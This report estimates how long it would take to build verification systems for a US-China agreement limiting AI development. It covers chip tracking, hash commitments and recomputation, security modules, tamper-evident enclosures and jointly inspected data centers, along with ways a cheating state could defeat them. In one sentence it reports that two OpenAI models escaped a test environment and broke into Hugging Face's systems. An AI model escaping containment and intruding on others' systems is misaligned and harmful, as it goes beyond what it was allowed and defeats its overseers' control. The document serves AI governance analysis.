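# How long it would take to build high-security verification for AI arms control

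## What the verification systems must do and what counts as ready

In arms control, verification means checking that a party to an agreement is following its rules, mainly by detecting violations. For an agreement that limits AI development, the verifier would be a state or an international body, and the inspected party would be the state whose computing it checks. Researchers have drafted several agreements of this kind for rivals such as the United States and China. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that many of the technologies these drafts depend on did not exist yet or had never been stress-tested. How soon rival governments could rely on such an agreement therefore depends on how long the equipment takes to build, test and install.

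On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,386 by September 19. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

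The AI workers who signed the letter want the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, according to Nolan's Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel would let them talk after something goes wrong, but it would not let either government check what the other's computers are doing.

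### Why inspectors would start with the chips

An AI chip is a processor specialized for running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in modern data centers. These chips are used for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question.

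The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases its case for inspection on the fact that chips are harder to copy and hide than algorithms and data. Frontier AI needs large amounts of computing, and the hardware takes up space and power that outsiders can detect. Governments can count the hardware or withhold it. Few companies have enough of it, and very few can make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines. A verifier with inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly every new AI chip.

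Chips already in the world are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but a search for large data centers located buildings holding only 15% of the total. A verifier therefore has to check the chips under monitoring, bring new chips under monitoring, and find covert compute, meaning chips that a party has hidden from the agreement. Most of the designs with published timelines address only the monitored chips, and even a perfect monitoring device in a declared data center gives no information about an undeclared one.

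Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly the scale of frontier development, because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on smaller computing clusters and even consumer hardware. This limit may exclude small but dangerous uses of existing models.

### Three rules and the evidence each needs

The system a verifier must build depends on what the treaty forbids. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering company building a pilot system, lists three claims that a government might want to check. These claims, turned into treaty rules, are a useful test for any design.

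**The no-training rule** lets these chips run inference but not train anything. A verifier can partly check this from physical evidence, namely the wiring, the volume of traffic and the power draw. When thousands of chips train one model together, they normally have to exchange results after every batch of data, so they need fast links. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit those links and have inspectors switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. Newer training methods weaken the physical evidence because they let groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Chips that can only do inference would be a neater solution, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that owners could probably convert some of today's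 inference chips to training without much effort, and it estimates that suitable new designs are one to four years away.

The **approved-model rule** allows these chips to run only models that have passed agreed safety tests. Power meters are of little use here because a banned model and an approved one of the same size can draw the same power and send similar amounts of traffic. The verifier needs a fingerprint of the approved model, a record of its inputs and outputs, and a way to confirm that the approved model produced those outputs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft also from MIRI, Cankaya argues from cases like this that totals, such as the amount of computation spent on training, provide too little information, and that the equipment must capture evidence of every individual piece of work. Such equipment is much more ambitious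 than a meter. If the treaty also bans some uses of approved models, a person or a machine must also examine the content of the requests.

Under the **declared-plan rule**, training may go ahead only with the agreed code and data. The inspected party would have to hand over or commit to its code, its data and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the half-trained model. Inspectors would then check that the plan is acceptable, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes them reading the submitted code for forbidden methods. They would also check that the chips followed the plan, which is harder. An inference request has a clear beginning and end, but training runs for long stretches between checkpoints with all the machines depending on one another. Repeating one stretch could tie up the whole data center, as the essay *If you can't trust, then verify*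 points out.

Each of these rules needs its own lead-time estimate, because equipment good enough to enforce the no-training rule might be useless for the other two.

### The adversary

Commercial security already offers something that resembles verification. Recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, support confidential computing, in which the chip runs code in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also issue a signed statement of what it ran. A bank can use this to process customer records on a rented machine, but it has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody will take the chip apart in a laboratory.

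High-security verification has to hold up against a government that is trying to cheat and that controls the site, the staff, the software and perhaps the chip supply. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspected government colludes with all of its domestic companies. It can order engineers to lie to inspectors, and it can secretly build a copy of the verification equipment and practice attacks until one works reliably. If it controls the chip factories, it can also tamper with the chips themselves. Researchers have sabotaged chips by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon during fabrication, which adds no circuitry for an optical inspection to find.

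Commercial features fall short of this standard, at least for now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged confidential computing unlikely to be secure against everything a state can do, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it needs more research before regulators could depend on it in AI chips. Cankaya objects that Beijing would also have to believe that an American chip company could resist the American government, a problem that no improvement to the chip would solve.

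The verifier may want to steal the inspected party's models, and monitoring equipment inside a data center would give it a good way to do so. Each side must therefore be able to rely on a system that the other would like to subvert. Cankaya sorts everything in the building by how far it should be trusted. Guards and sensors continuously track who enters, which machines they touch and how the monitoring cables run. Inspectors check seals, simple optical parts and the origin of devices by random sample. Neither side trusts a chip made outside its own country, however often inspectors have examined it.

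A state that cheats on a treaty, rather than walking out of it, wants to stay hidden, which favors the verifier. Cankaya borrows a result from cryptography: cheating is not worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the loss from getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. A state that stands to gain 10 and lose 100 is better off complying once the chance of detection passes 10%. The equipment therefore only needs to make violations that matter too risky to try, not make every violation impossible.

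### Hash commitments and recomputation

Most designs for checking the approved-model and declared-plan rules combine hash commitments with recomputation. A hash commitment is a short digital fingerprint of some data, handed over in advance. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and the fingerprint does not reveal the data. Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result.

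Suppose a monitored data center may run only Model A. On Monday it answers request number 4,071. A device on the data cable computes a fingerprint of the answer and sends only that fingerprint to the verifier, so the request and the answer stay in the building. Three weeks later the verifier picks 4,071 at random. The inspected party must put the stored request, the stored answer and Model A into a sealed computer on site. The computer fingerprints the stored answer and compares the result with Monday's fingerprint. Then it runs Model A on the request again and compares the output with the stored answer. If both checks succeed, only a signed "pass" leaves the room.

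Now suppose the data center secretly used Model B on Monday. If the inspected party submits the true answer, Model A will not reproduce it. If it submits a fake answer that Model A would have given, the fingerprint will not match. To make the fingerprint match, it would have had to prepare the fake answer before knowing which request the verifier would choose.

The verifier can keep the sample small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 300 clean checks the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, and after 10,000 the bound is 0.03%, however large the data center is. This covers only work that left a fingerprint, and a server could do other work whose results never cross the cable, so *If you can't trust,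 then verify* goes too far in concluding that cheating becomes almost impossible to hide at this point. And in a data center with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work is as much as 1,000 chips can do, so the negotiators have to decide how much hidden work they can accept.

Because AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, the same request can produce slightly different outputs on two runs. A cheater could blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrated re-runs of inference that match to the last bit, which removes much of this excuse for inference.

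### From research to reliance

A working demonstration is an early step toward a system that a government could stake its security on.

| Stage | What exists when it ends |
|---|---|
| Research | A method that works on paper or in a small experiment |
| Prototype | A device that works on a few real servers |
| Red-team testing | A list of successful attacks, from experts who tried to defeat the device on purpose |
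| Redesign | A version that withstands those attacks and another round of testing |
| Manufacture | Enough units, from a supply chain that the side relying on them can trust |
| Installation | Units in place in the data centers, with guards, seals and sensors around them |
| Acceptance | Agreement between both governments on the design and on what follows an alarm |
| Trained inspectors | People who can run the system and investigate what it finds |

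In 2026 the field was somewhere between the second and third rows. Amodo was building a recomputation pilot on a single rack of servers, and the startup Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded red team controlled the test plan. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November paper with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and discussion with public authorities.

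The later rows are easy to underestimate. Monitoring all 20.2 million chips, at eight chips to a server, would require manufacturers to equip about 2.5 million servers. Cankaya expects governments and companies to balk if the equipment costs more than a tenth of the hardware it monitors. Acceptance also requires the two governments to agree in advance on how to tell whether a failed check was caused by cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. Otherwise, the cheater will plead malfunction and the honest party will face false accusations. The governments can settle some of this while the engineers work, and inspectors can train on prototypes. But a successful attack late in testing sends the design back several rows.

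An estimate of "two years" is therefore hard to interpret without a stated endpoint. Suppose a program starts in January 2027 and takes two years. If the count ends when a prototype survives its red team, then in January 2029 the program has a few racks of good equipment and no factory order. If it ends with manufacture, the equipment has been built but is still in a warehouse. A government can rely on the system that month only if the two years also include training the inspectors.

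Published figures differ in this way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported expert estimates for verification hardware built into chips that ranged from two years "to production at scale" to total impossibility. The same brief also gave a few years for developing on-chip verification and putting it on enough of the world's chips, an estimate that ends at installation. Cankaya wants deployment in weeks or months, but counts from the point when a finished design exists and suppliers already stock the parts. Negotiators need to know the lead time, from the decision to build a tool until it is in use at the scale the agreement requires. The optimists' two-year estimate covers only the time to production.

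## Security modules and new chips: one to five years

A verifier that does not trust an AI chip could add a security module, a small, separate computer that monitors the chip, reports on it and perhaps restricts it. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors whether anyone has opened it, would hold both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2024), estimates that adding modules and enclosures to existing chips or servers would likely take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to saturate the world's stock.

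On those figures, a program that began in January 2027 would have its retrofit between January 2028 and January 2030, and secure chips would come to dominate between 2029 and 2032. Scher and Thiergart give only brief reasons for their ranges, and other published figures suggest the lower ends are too optimistic.

### What has to start early

Scher and Thiergart asked which verification tools governments could set up quickly once they wanted to, and which need years of work first. They list six that need years of work: security modules, a computing facility that both sides trust, tracking of existing chips, tracking of the chip supply chain, inference-only chips, and security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving the data center.

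Technicians have to find a chip before they can fit a security module to it. Tracking chips needs no new technology, but it gets harder each time a chip changes hands without a record. Scher and Thiergart wanted the US government to track resales of Nvidia's H100 chips throughout 2025, and suggested paying small owners to move their chips into large data centers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

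According to Scher and Thiergart, a retrofitted module can be much slower than the AI chip it monitors, so its designers can keep it simple. They see a difficulty in convincing both governments that the module contains no backdoor. The main precedent they cite is OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips that is far less powerful than an AI processor.

They also write that one version of the module could likely be designed and tested in under two years "and then retrofitted to existing chips." If design and testing take the full two years and the three-year figure includes installation, one year remains for manufacturing and fitting. Crews would have to equip nearly 7,000 servers a day to reach all of the roughly 2.5 million in that year. The retrofit estimate is much easier to believe for a treaty that covers a few dozen large sites.

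### How a security module works

The fullest public design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), places the module, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can access all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. One enclosure can hold one or more AI chips.

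Suppose a treaty lets a server run only Model A and forbids it to train anything. A module could enforce this in four steps:

1. **Setup.** The module generates two matching keys inside its sealed enclosure. The private key never leaves. Inspectors record the public key next to the server's serial number.
2. **Loading.** The operator sends the weights of Model A to the chip, and they pass through the module on the way. The module computes their fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint in the treaty. If the two differ, it does not pass the weights on.
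3. **Running.** Requests go in and answers come out. The module caps the data that the chip can exchange with other chips, leaving enough for answers but too little for a large training run.
4. **Reporting.** The verifier sends the module a random number. The module writes a short statement of what it allowed and blocked, adds the time and the random number, and signs everything with its private key. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. The random number proves that the statement is fresh, since nobody could have recorded it the day before.

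Petrie and Aarne call a module on the data path an interlock. With an interlock, the verifier does not need to trust anything the AI chip reports about itself. A module that only measures the chip's power draw is easier to build, but it could not enforce the approved-model rule.

A cap on training is harder to enforce because it applies to the whole run. If each module limited only its own chip, an operator could spread a forbidden run over more chips. The modules therefore have to identify one another and exchange messages that the operator cannot forge. Petrie and Aarne work through such a scheme for counting the arithmetic operations in a training run across many chips.

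The design is flexible because the rules are software, which can be updated. The module accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. If the US and Chinese governments each hold a veto, neither can loosen the rules or add a backdoor on its own. But a veto can also delay repairs, because both governments must approve the fix for any flaw found in the module, and the one that benefits from the flaw can stall.

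### What the enclosure has to do

Everything above depends on keeping the private key secret. An engineer who opened the casing and copied the key could use a laptop to sign reports that looked valid, whatever the AI chip was doing.

A tamper-evident enclosure makes this risky because opening it leaves traces. For instance, the manufacturer could mix reflective particles into the coating and photograph the pattern they form. Drilling a hole and refilling it would disturb the pattern, which inspectors could detect by comparing the casing with the photograph. As with records of declared work, inspectors only need to check a random sample. If a cheater had opened 2% of the enclosures, inspecting 150 would find at least one opened enclosure 95% of the time. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, because a state would have to open many enclosures to gain much by cheating.

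Traces of tampering do not deter a government that no longer hides what it is doing. If the treaty is supposed to limit what the chips can do even after a party withdraws, the enclosure has to respond to the attack. Sensors would detect the breach, and the module would erase its keys. An optional response in the FlexHEG design would also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it.

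An enclosure that can destroy its contents is hard to use in a working data center, because a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip and servers sometimes need repair. If one server in a hundred needed opening each year, inspectors would have to witness 25,000 repairs a year in a worldwide system. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for rare false alarms, compatibility with normal cooling, and either a way to do routine maintenance or clusters that keep working when some parts fail. They suggest, as a rough guide, that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires the equipment, and 20% if national leaders support it.

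### Adding modules to existing machines

The quickest changes are updates to firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, because a chip's manufacturer can make them without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe an update that would stop a chip unless a regulator periodically renewed its license. The regulator could renew the license only after seeing evidence of compliance. But firmware is no more secure than the chip it runs on. If an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, a chip without protection against this attack may accept forged firmware. The update would also need the manufacturer's signature, so an outside body could not issue it alone.

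A hardware module could go into a spare storage slot. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72 racks have eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read the memory of its chips, so a card in one of these slots could take snapshots of that memory and compare them with the declared work. Petrie and Aarne point out that the data passes through several other components on its way to the card, and a skilled cheater might rig one of them to supply false contents. They also note that Nvidia's confidential computing feature currently blocks such reads, so operators would have to choose between the card and confidential computing until Nvidia changed the feature.

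Petrie and Aarne think that replacing the network card is more promising. A server's traffic with other machines already goes through this card, so a secure version could block forbidden traffic, whereas a network tap only copies traffic. An outside company might be able to build the card without the chip designer's help, which would remove one long wait from the schedule. However, the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack also exchange data over internal links that bypass the card, so a secure card could limit what the rack does together with other racks but would reveal much less about what the 72 chips do among themselves.

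Another weakness of any retrofit is that somebody can separate it from the chip, so the enclosure has to surround both. It also has to fit around the cooling system and suit several server designs. The enclosure may well take longer to build than the processor.

The hardware built so far is modest compared with this plan. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on software to give a credible record of how someone trained a model. Neither approach puts a sealed processor on the data path. Scher and Thiergart's estimate counts from the decision to build the equipment, so the two years since its publication do not refute it. A program starting now would still have most of the engineering ahead of it, and I expect one year would be enough only for a partial retrofit.

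### Designing security into new chips

A manufacturer can also put the module on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip. Signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to intercept or alter, and nobody can divert chips before the module goes in, because the factory prints both from the same template. This option takes longer, and only the chip's designer can make the change. It also can't be added to chips that customers already own.

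To make a new chip, engineers first design the circuits, simulate them and finalize the layout. The factory then makes a small test batch, which takes months because each silicon wafer goes through many hundreds of steps. Engineers test the batch for faults that the simulations missed. A serious fault in the circuits requires a new layout and another batch. After testing, the factory produces the chip in volume, and other suppliers add memory and build the servers.

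A security chip will probably need more rounds of design and manufacturing than an ordinary one. A red team can study the plans early, but it cannot try physical attacks until it has a manufactured chip. If the team then extracts the chip's key, the project goes back to design. Both governments also have to inspect the result, which isn't required for commercial chips.

Nvidia does not publish its design timelines, but Petrie and Aarne cite outside reports that a major architecture change takes about three years from design to rollout. They roughly estimate that getting changes into all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. One year seems plausible only for a small change to a chip already well into development.

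The estimate also includes the time new chips take to displace old ones. Epoch AI found that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. This brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If work starts in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

This is hard to reconcile with the lower end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years, since displacement alone takes more than two years by Epoch AI's figures. The two estimates overlap between 3.7 and five years, so a negotiator who wants a single planning figure for new chips should use four or five years. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for this decade's big data center buildout. By their own figures, chips with built-in modules would have missed that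 date even if a manufacturer had started the day they published.

### How fast secure chips replace old ones

Suppose the world's total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and every new chip is secure from some day on. If the total on that day is 1, it is *g*^*t* after *t* years. The old chips provide at most 1 of that, so the secure share is at least 1 − 1/*g*^*t*. It is higher if some old chips have broken down or been retired.

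| Yearly growth in computing power | Secure share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.3 times | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 96% |

The middle row is an illustration that fits Epoch AI's displacement times fairly well. If the total grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, old chips would make up about 11% of it after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years.

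Growth could easily be slower. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the exponential trend can be relied on past 2030, when AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A treaty might slow growth sooner. If governments agree to pause AI development, companies will have less reason to buy new chips, so secure chips will replace older ones more slowly. If computing power grew 1.5 times a year instead of 2.3, secure chips would take more than six years to reach a 92% share, rather than three. The formula also assumes that every manufacturer switches to secure chips on the same day. If only half of the new computing power were secure, the share after three years of growth at 2.3 times a year would be 46%.

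Even 92% leaves a large problem, because the old chips' share can fall without their number falling. If owners kept all of today's 20.2 million frontier chips running, those chips would make up the remaining 8%.

Old chips would also become more useful to a cheater as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, or about 27 over three years. On that trend, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's measure of when old chips stop being competitive at the frontier is therefore the wrong test for a treaty that sets a fixed ceiling on capability, because chips that can't compete at the frontier could still be used to exceed the ceiling.

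A cheater also wouldn't have to gather the chips in one conspicuous building. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it raised the cost by 30%.

While it waits, the verifier therefore has to retrofit the old chips, have their owners move them to guarded sites, or insist that the owners switch them off. Switching them off would be the fastest way to raise the share of chips that are secure, but doing so on the first day would shut down nearly all of the world's AI.

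### What today's chips already offer

Some protection is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 passed a US government standard for cryptographic products at Level 2 of four, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Level 2 requires that physical tampering leave evidence. Level 3 is the first to require that a device detect a break-in and erase its secrets. A treaty module would need at least Level 3 if it had to keep its key from an owner with a laboratory.

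Nvidia has also begun to check where its chips are. In December 2025, it presented optional software for monitoring the health of customers' chips. The software could also indicate which country a chip was in, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, at companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. It wants to combat smuggling, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

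The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Several servers in different places narrow the location down further.

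Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the result is approximate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles for this type of method. According to Voltgrid News, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but would not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

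CSET's researchers compared the method with mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. They told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. But they were judging a tool for export control, which only needs to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) warns of "significant shortcomings" even for that purpose.

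A hostile government would have better ways to cheat than a smuggler would. The chip proves its identity with a key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can put it in a computer at the permitted address. That computer will reply on time while the chip is used somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, the method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy. To support a treaty, it would have to work on millions of chips while a government's engineers tried to imitate them.

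Older chips such as the H100 are also a gap. Nvidia says the signed self-reports behind Fleet Intelligence work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News. Fleet Intelligence supports audits by the US Commerce Department, and CSET would have a third party certified by the same department run the servers. Beijing is unlikely to accept either arrangement as a neutral check on American chips. And a verifier that knew the exact location of every chip would still not know whether any of them was training a forbidden model.

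## A data center that both sides have checked: a few years

A verifier could also leave the AI chips as they are, record the data that goes in and out of each group of chips, and have a computer that both sides trust examine the record. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the University of Oxford, describes such a scheme. The study concludes that rules on AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

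### What "a few years" covers

The phrase stands for several figures with different endpoints.

| Time | What would exist at the end |
|---|---|
| Several months, at best | Recording hardware, designed, built and deployed |
| About one year | Checks at a small number of key data centers, after a crash program |
| One to three years | More robust checks that cover more computing |
| Five years | Verifiable rules on data-center AI in general |

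The last row comes from a table in which Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort and judge what could then be verified. They don't forecast that the work would take five years. If a crash program began in January 2027, the first few sites would be ready in January 2028, with broader coverage by January 2030 at the latest.

The authors say the main governments would have to want the system, pay for research, build and install the equipment, and let their engineers work with the other side's, as American and Soviet teams did on nuclear verification. Outsiders would get cash rewards for finding flaws. The authors don't give a budget or headcount, or say how many data centers the one-year program would reach.

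What counts as success is also partly undefined. The system should check compliance with rules down to individual bytes of data, across many sites, without exposing either side's secrets. But the paper leaves negotiators to decide how certain the verifier must be and how much hardware the system must cover. It raises the question of how much a country's rival should worry about the other 20% of its computing if a perfect system covered 80%.

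### Pessimistic about the task, hopeful about the effort

Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so the verifier has to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, which would let a cheater do more with the same number of chips.

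Their other two assumptions, both political, are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. A verifier therefore can't exempt the most sensitive computers or ask to read what is on them.

A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. However, none of the four assumptions is about how fast people would do the work. The time estimate depends on rival governments cooperating from the start and on several unsolved research problems having solutions.

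### The recording hardware and the shared data center

The first part of the scheme is narrow-purpose verification hardware, which does one simple job. The main example is a recording device for a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together. The device sits at a gateway that carries all traffic between the pod and the outside. It saves a full copy of the traffic for the inspected party and sends the verifier only a hash commitment.

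One device can serve a whole pod, whereas the security modules described in the previous section sit next to each chip or server. The device also doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. But it doesn't record traffic that stays inside the pod. Recording all the traffic between individual chips would be impractical, so inspectors would have to check the pod's contents and then monitor it with cameras and other sensors. Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod can be before too much goes unrecorded.

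Confidential computing, which recent AI chips already support, could produce the commitments instead. The two methods could also run side by side, so that a cheater would have to defeat both. Measurements of power, heat, sound and vibration could provide further evidence. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal the data a chip is processing, so averages over longer periods are safer.

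The second part is a mutually verified data center, which would run the verifier's secret tests on the inspected party's secret data. It would probably be in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect the building and equipment, and nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. Having several such centers in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

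### One batch of training data, from chip to verdict

Suppose a treaty bans training on instructions for making nerve agents. A company is using a pod of 72 chips to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further. On March 3, a batch of text enters the pod. The chips use it to adjust the model's weights and produce a new checkpoint. The gateway device saves the batch and the checkpoint on the company's own disks and sends the verifier a fingerprint of each.

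In April the verifier picks this batch at random. The company encrypts its saved copies so that only a particular machine in the shared data center can open them. That machine decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints and compares them with the ones from March. If they match, the company has handed over the real data.

The machine then runs the verifier's test, perhaps an AI model that recognizes weapons chemistry. It can also repeat this stretch of training to confirm that the batch produced the checkpoint. Both governments receive the same yes-or-no answer, and the machine erases the company's data.

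The company can read the code that runs the test, but part of the test has to stay hidden, because a company that knew exactly what the test looked for could disguise forbidden text to get past it. But a dishonest verifier could spy by writing a hidden test that returns "no" whenever the data mentions a certain secret project. After enough such tests, the verifier would learn a good deal. Harack and colleagues suggest, as an idea for research, developing public tests that both sides trust and using them to check what the hidden ones do.

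If a "no" is disputed, a human might need to look at the data. The assessor would work inside the facility and send out only a yes or no, perhaps with a flag that observers outside can see. Because nobody can erase a person's memory, the strictest version would have assessors live in isolation for years afterward. The authors think this is unworkable in most cases but keep it as a last resort for saving a treaty.

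There is also a delay before anyone tests the evidence, and the company could finish a forbidden model in that time. To guard against this, hardware could lock each finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the verifier would release its key only after the model passed. The drawback is that a rival government could hold up a model that was very expensive to train.

The scheme has a larger gap when AI agents use the internet or other outside tools. The shared data center can't rerun what happens outside it, and the agent could use those tools to send data out or bring it in. Harack and colleagues say their scheme can't verify such work on its own. This gap matters more now than in 2025 because AI companies increasingly sell agents that work online.

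### How rivals could trust the chips

One side, or a company under its influence, will probably have made the chips in the shared data center, so the other side has reason to distrust them. A sabotaged chip could produce a false verification result or leak the secrets it handles, and preventing one may not prevent the other.

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image all of them without destroying the chip. Inspectors could take sample chips apart, photographing each layer with a scanning microscope and then stripping it off to reach the next. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible for a whole chip. Inspectors would also need to compare the images with the true design, which chip companies guard closely. Even then, they could miss sabotage that adds no circuitry, such as the altered chemical treatment described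 earlier.

**Random selection.** No known test can prove that two chips are identical, so finding no altered chips in a sample doesn't prove that the rest are unaltered. Sampling works well against cheating that requires many altered chips, such as hiding a large training run. It works badly in the shared data center, where a single altered chip might sit next to unencrypted secrets. If one chip in 1,000 is bad, destructively inspecting 100 at random finds it only 10% of the time. The facility could draw its chips at random from ordinary commercial stock, which would force a saboteur to alter many more of them. This doesn't help if the flaw is in the design, because every chip would have it.

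**Simpler or older chips.** Engineers can reliably image chips that have a single layer and larger features. The two sides could also agree on an open design and watch an older factory make it. These chips are slower, but they may be fast enough for sensors and perhaps for the recording devices. Researchers don't yet know whether slow, trusted devices can keep up with a modern data center's traffic.

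Simple chips aren't enough for the shared data center, however, because it has to run large AI models on secret data. It is the only part of the scheme that strictly requires confidential computing or something similar, and at this scale that currently means using the advanced chips that neither side can fully inspect.

**Duplicate systems.** Each side could supply its own recording device for the same gateway. Both would fingerprint the traffic, but only the inspected party's device would keep a full copy. If the fingerprints differed, both governments would know something was wrong. A third device from a neutral supplier could help show which of the two was at fault.

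The shared data center could use the same approach by running each test on one American and one Chinese system and accepting only matching answers. A saboteur would then have to corrupt both systems to produce a false "yes." But duplicates don't protect the secrets, since every extra machine that handles the evidence could leak it. The building itself would have to stop leaks. Cutting it off from all outside networks would help, but then the governments' own cameras and sensors inside would have no easy way to send data out.

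The two sides must even test equipment under joint supervision, because whoever handles a device last could tamper with it. Harack and colleagues propose a laboratory where both teams test hardware together. If the tests are quick and cheap, the teams could instead pass the device back and forth in an order set by radioactive decay, so that neither would know which test was the last.

### What needs research and what needs money

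| Part of the scheme | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints and encryption | No new invention |
| Inspection of buildings and equipment | Inspectors and money, with methods adapted from nuclear arms control |
| Recording devices | Research on speed and trust, then manufacture and installation |
| Tests of data, code and models | Research, then constant updating |
| The shared building | A political decision on the site, then construction |
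| Security of the shared data center | Research, because no robust public solution exists |
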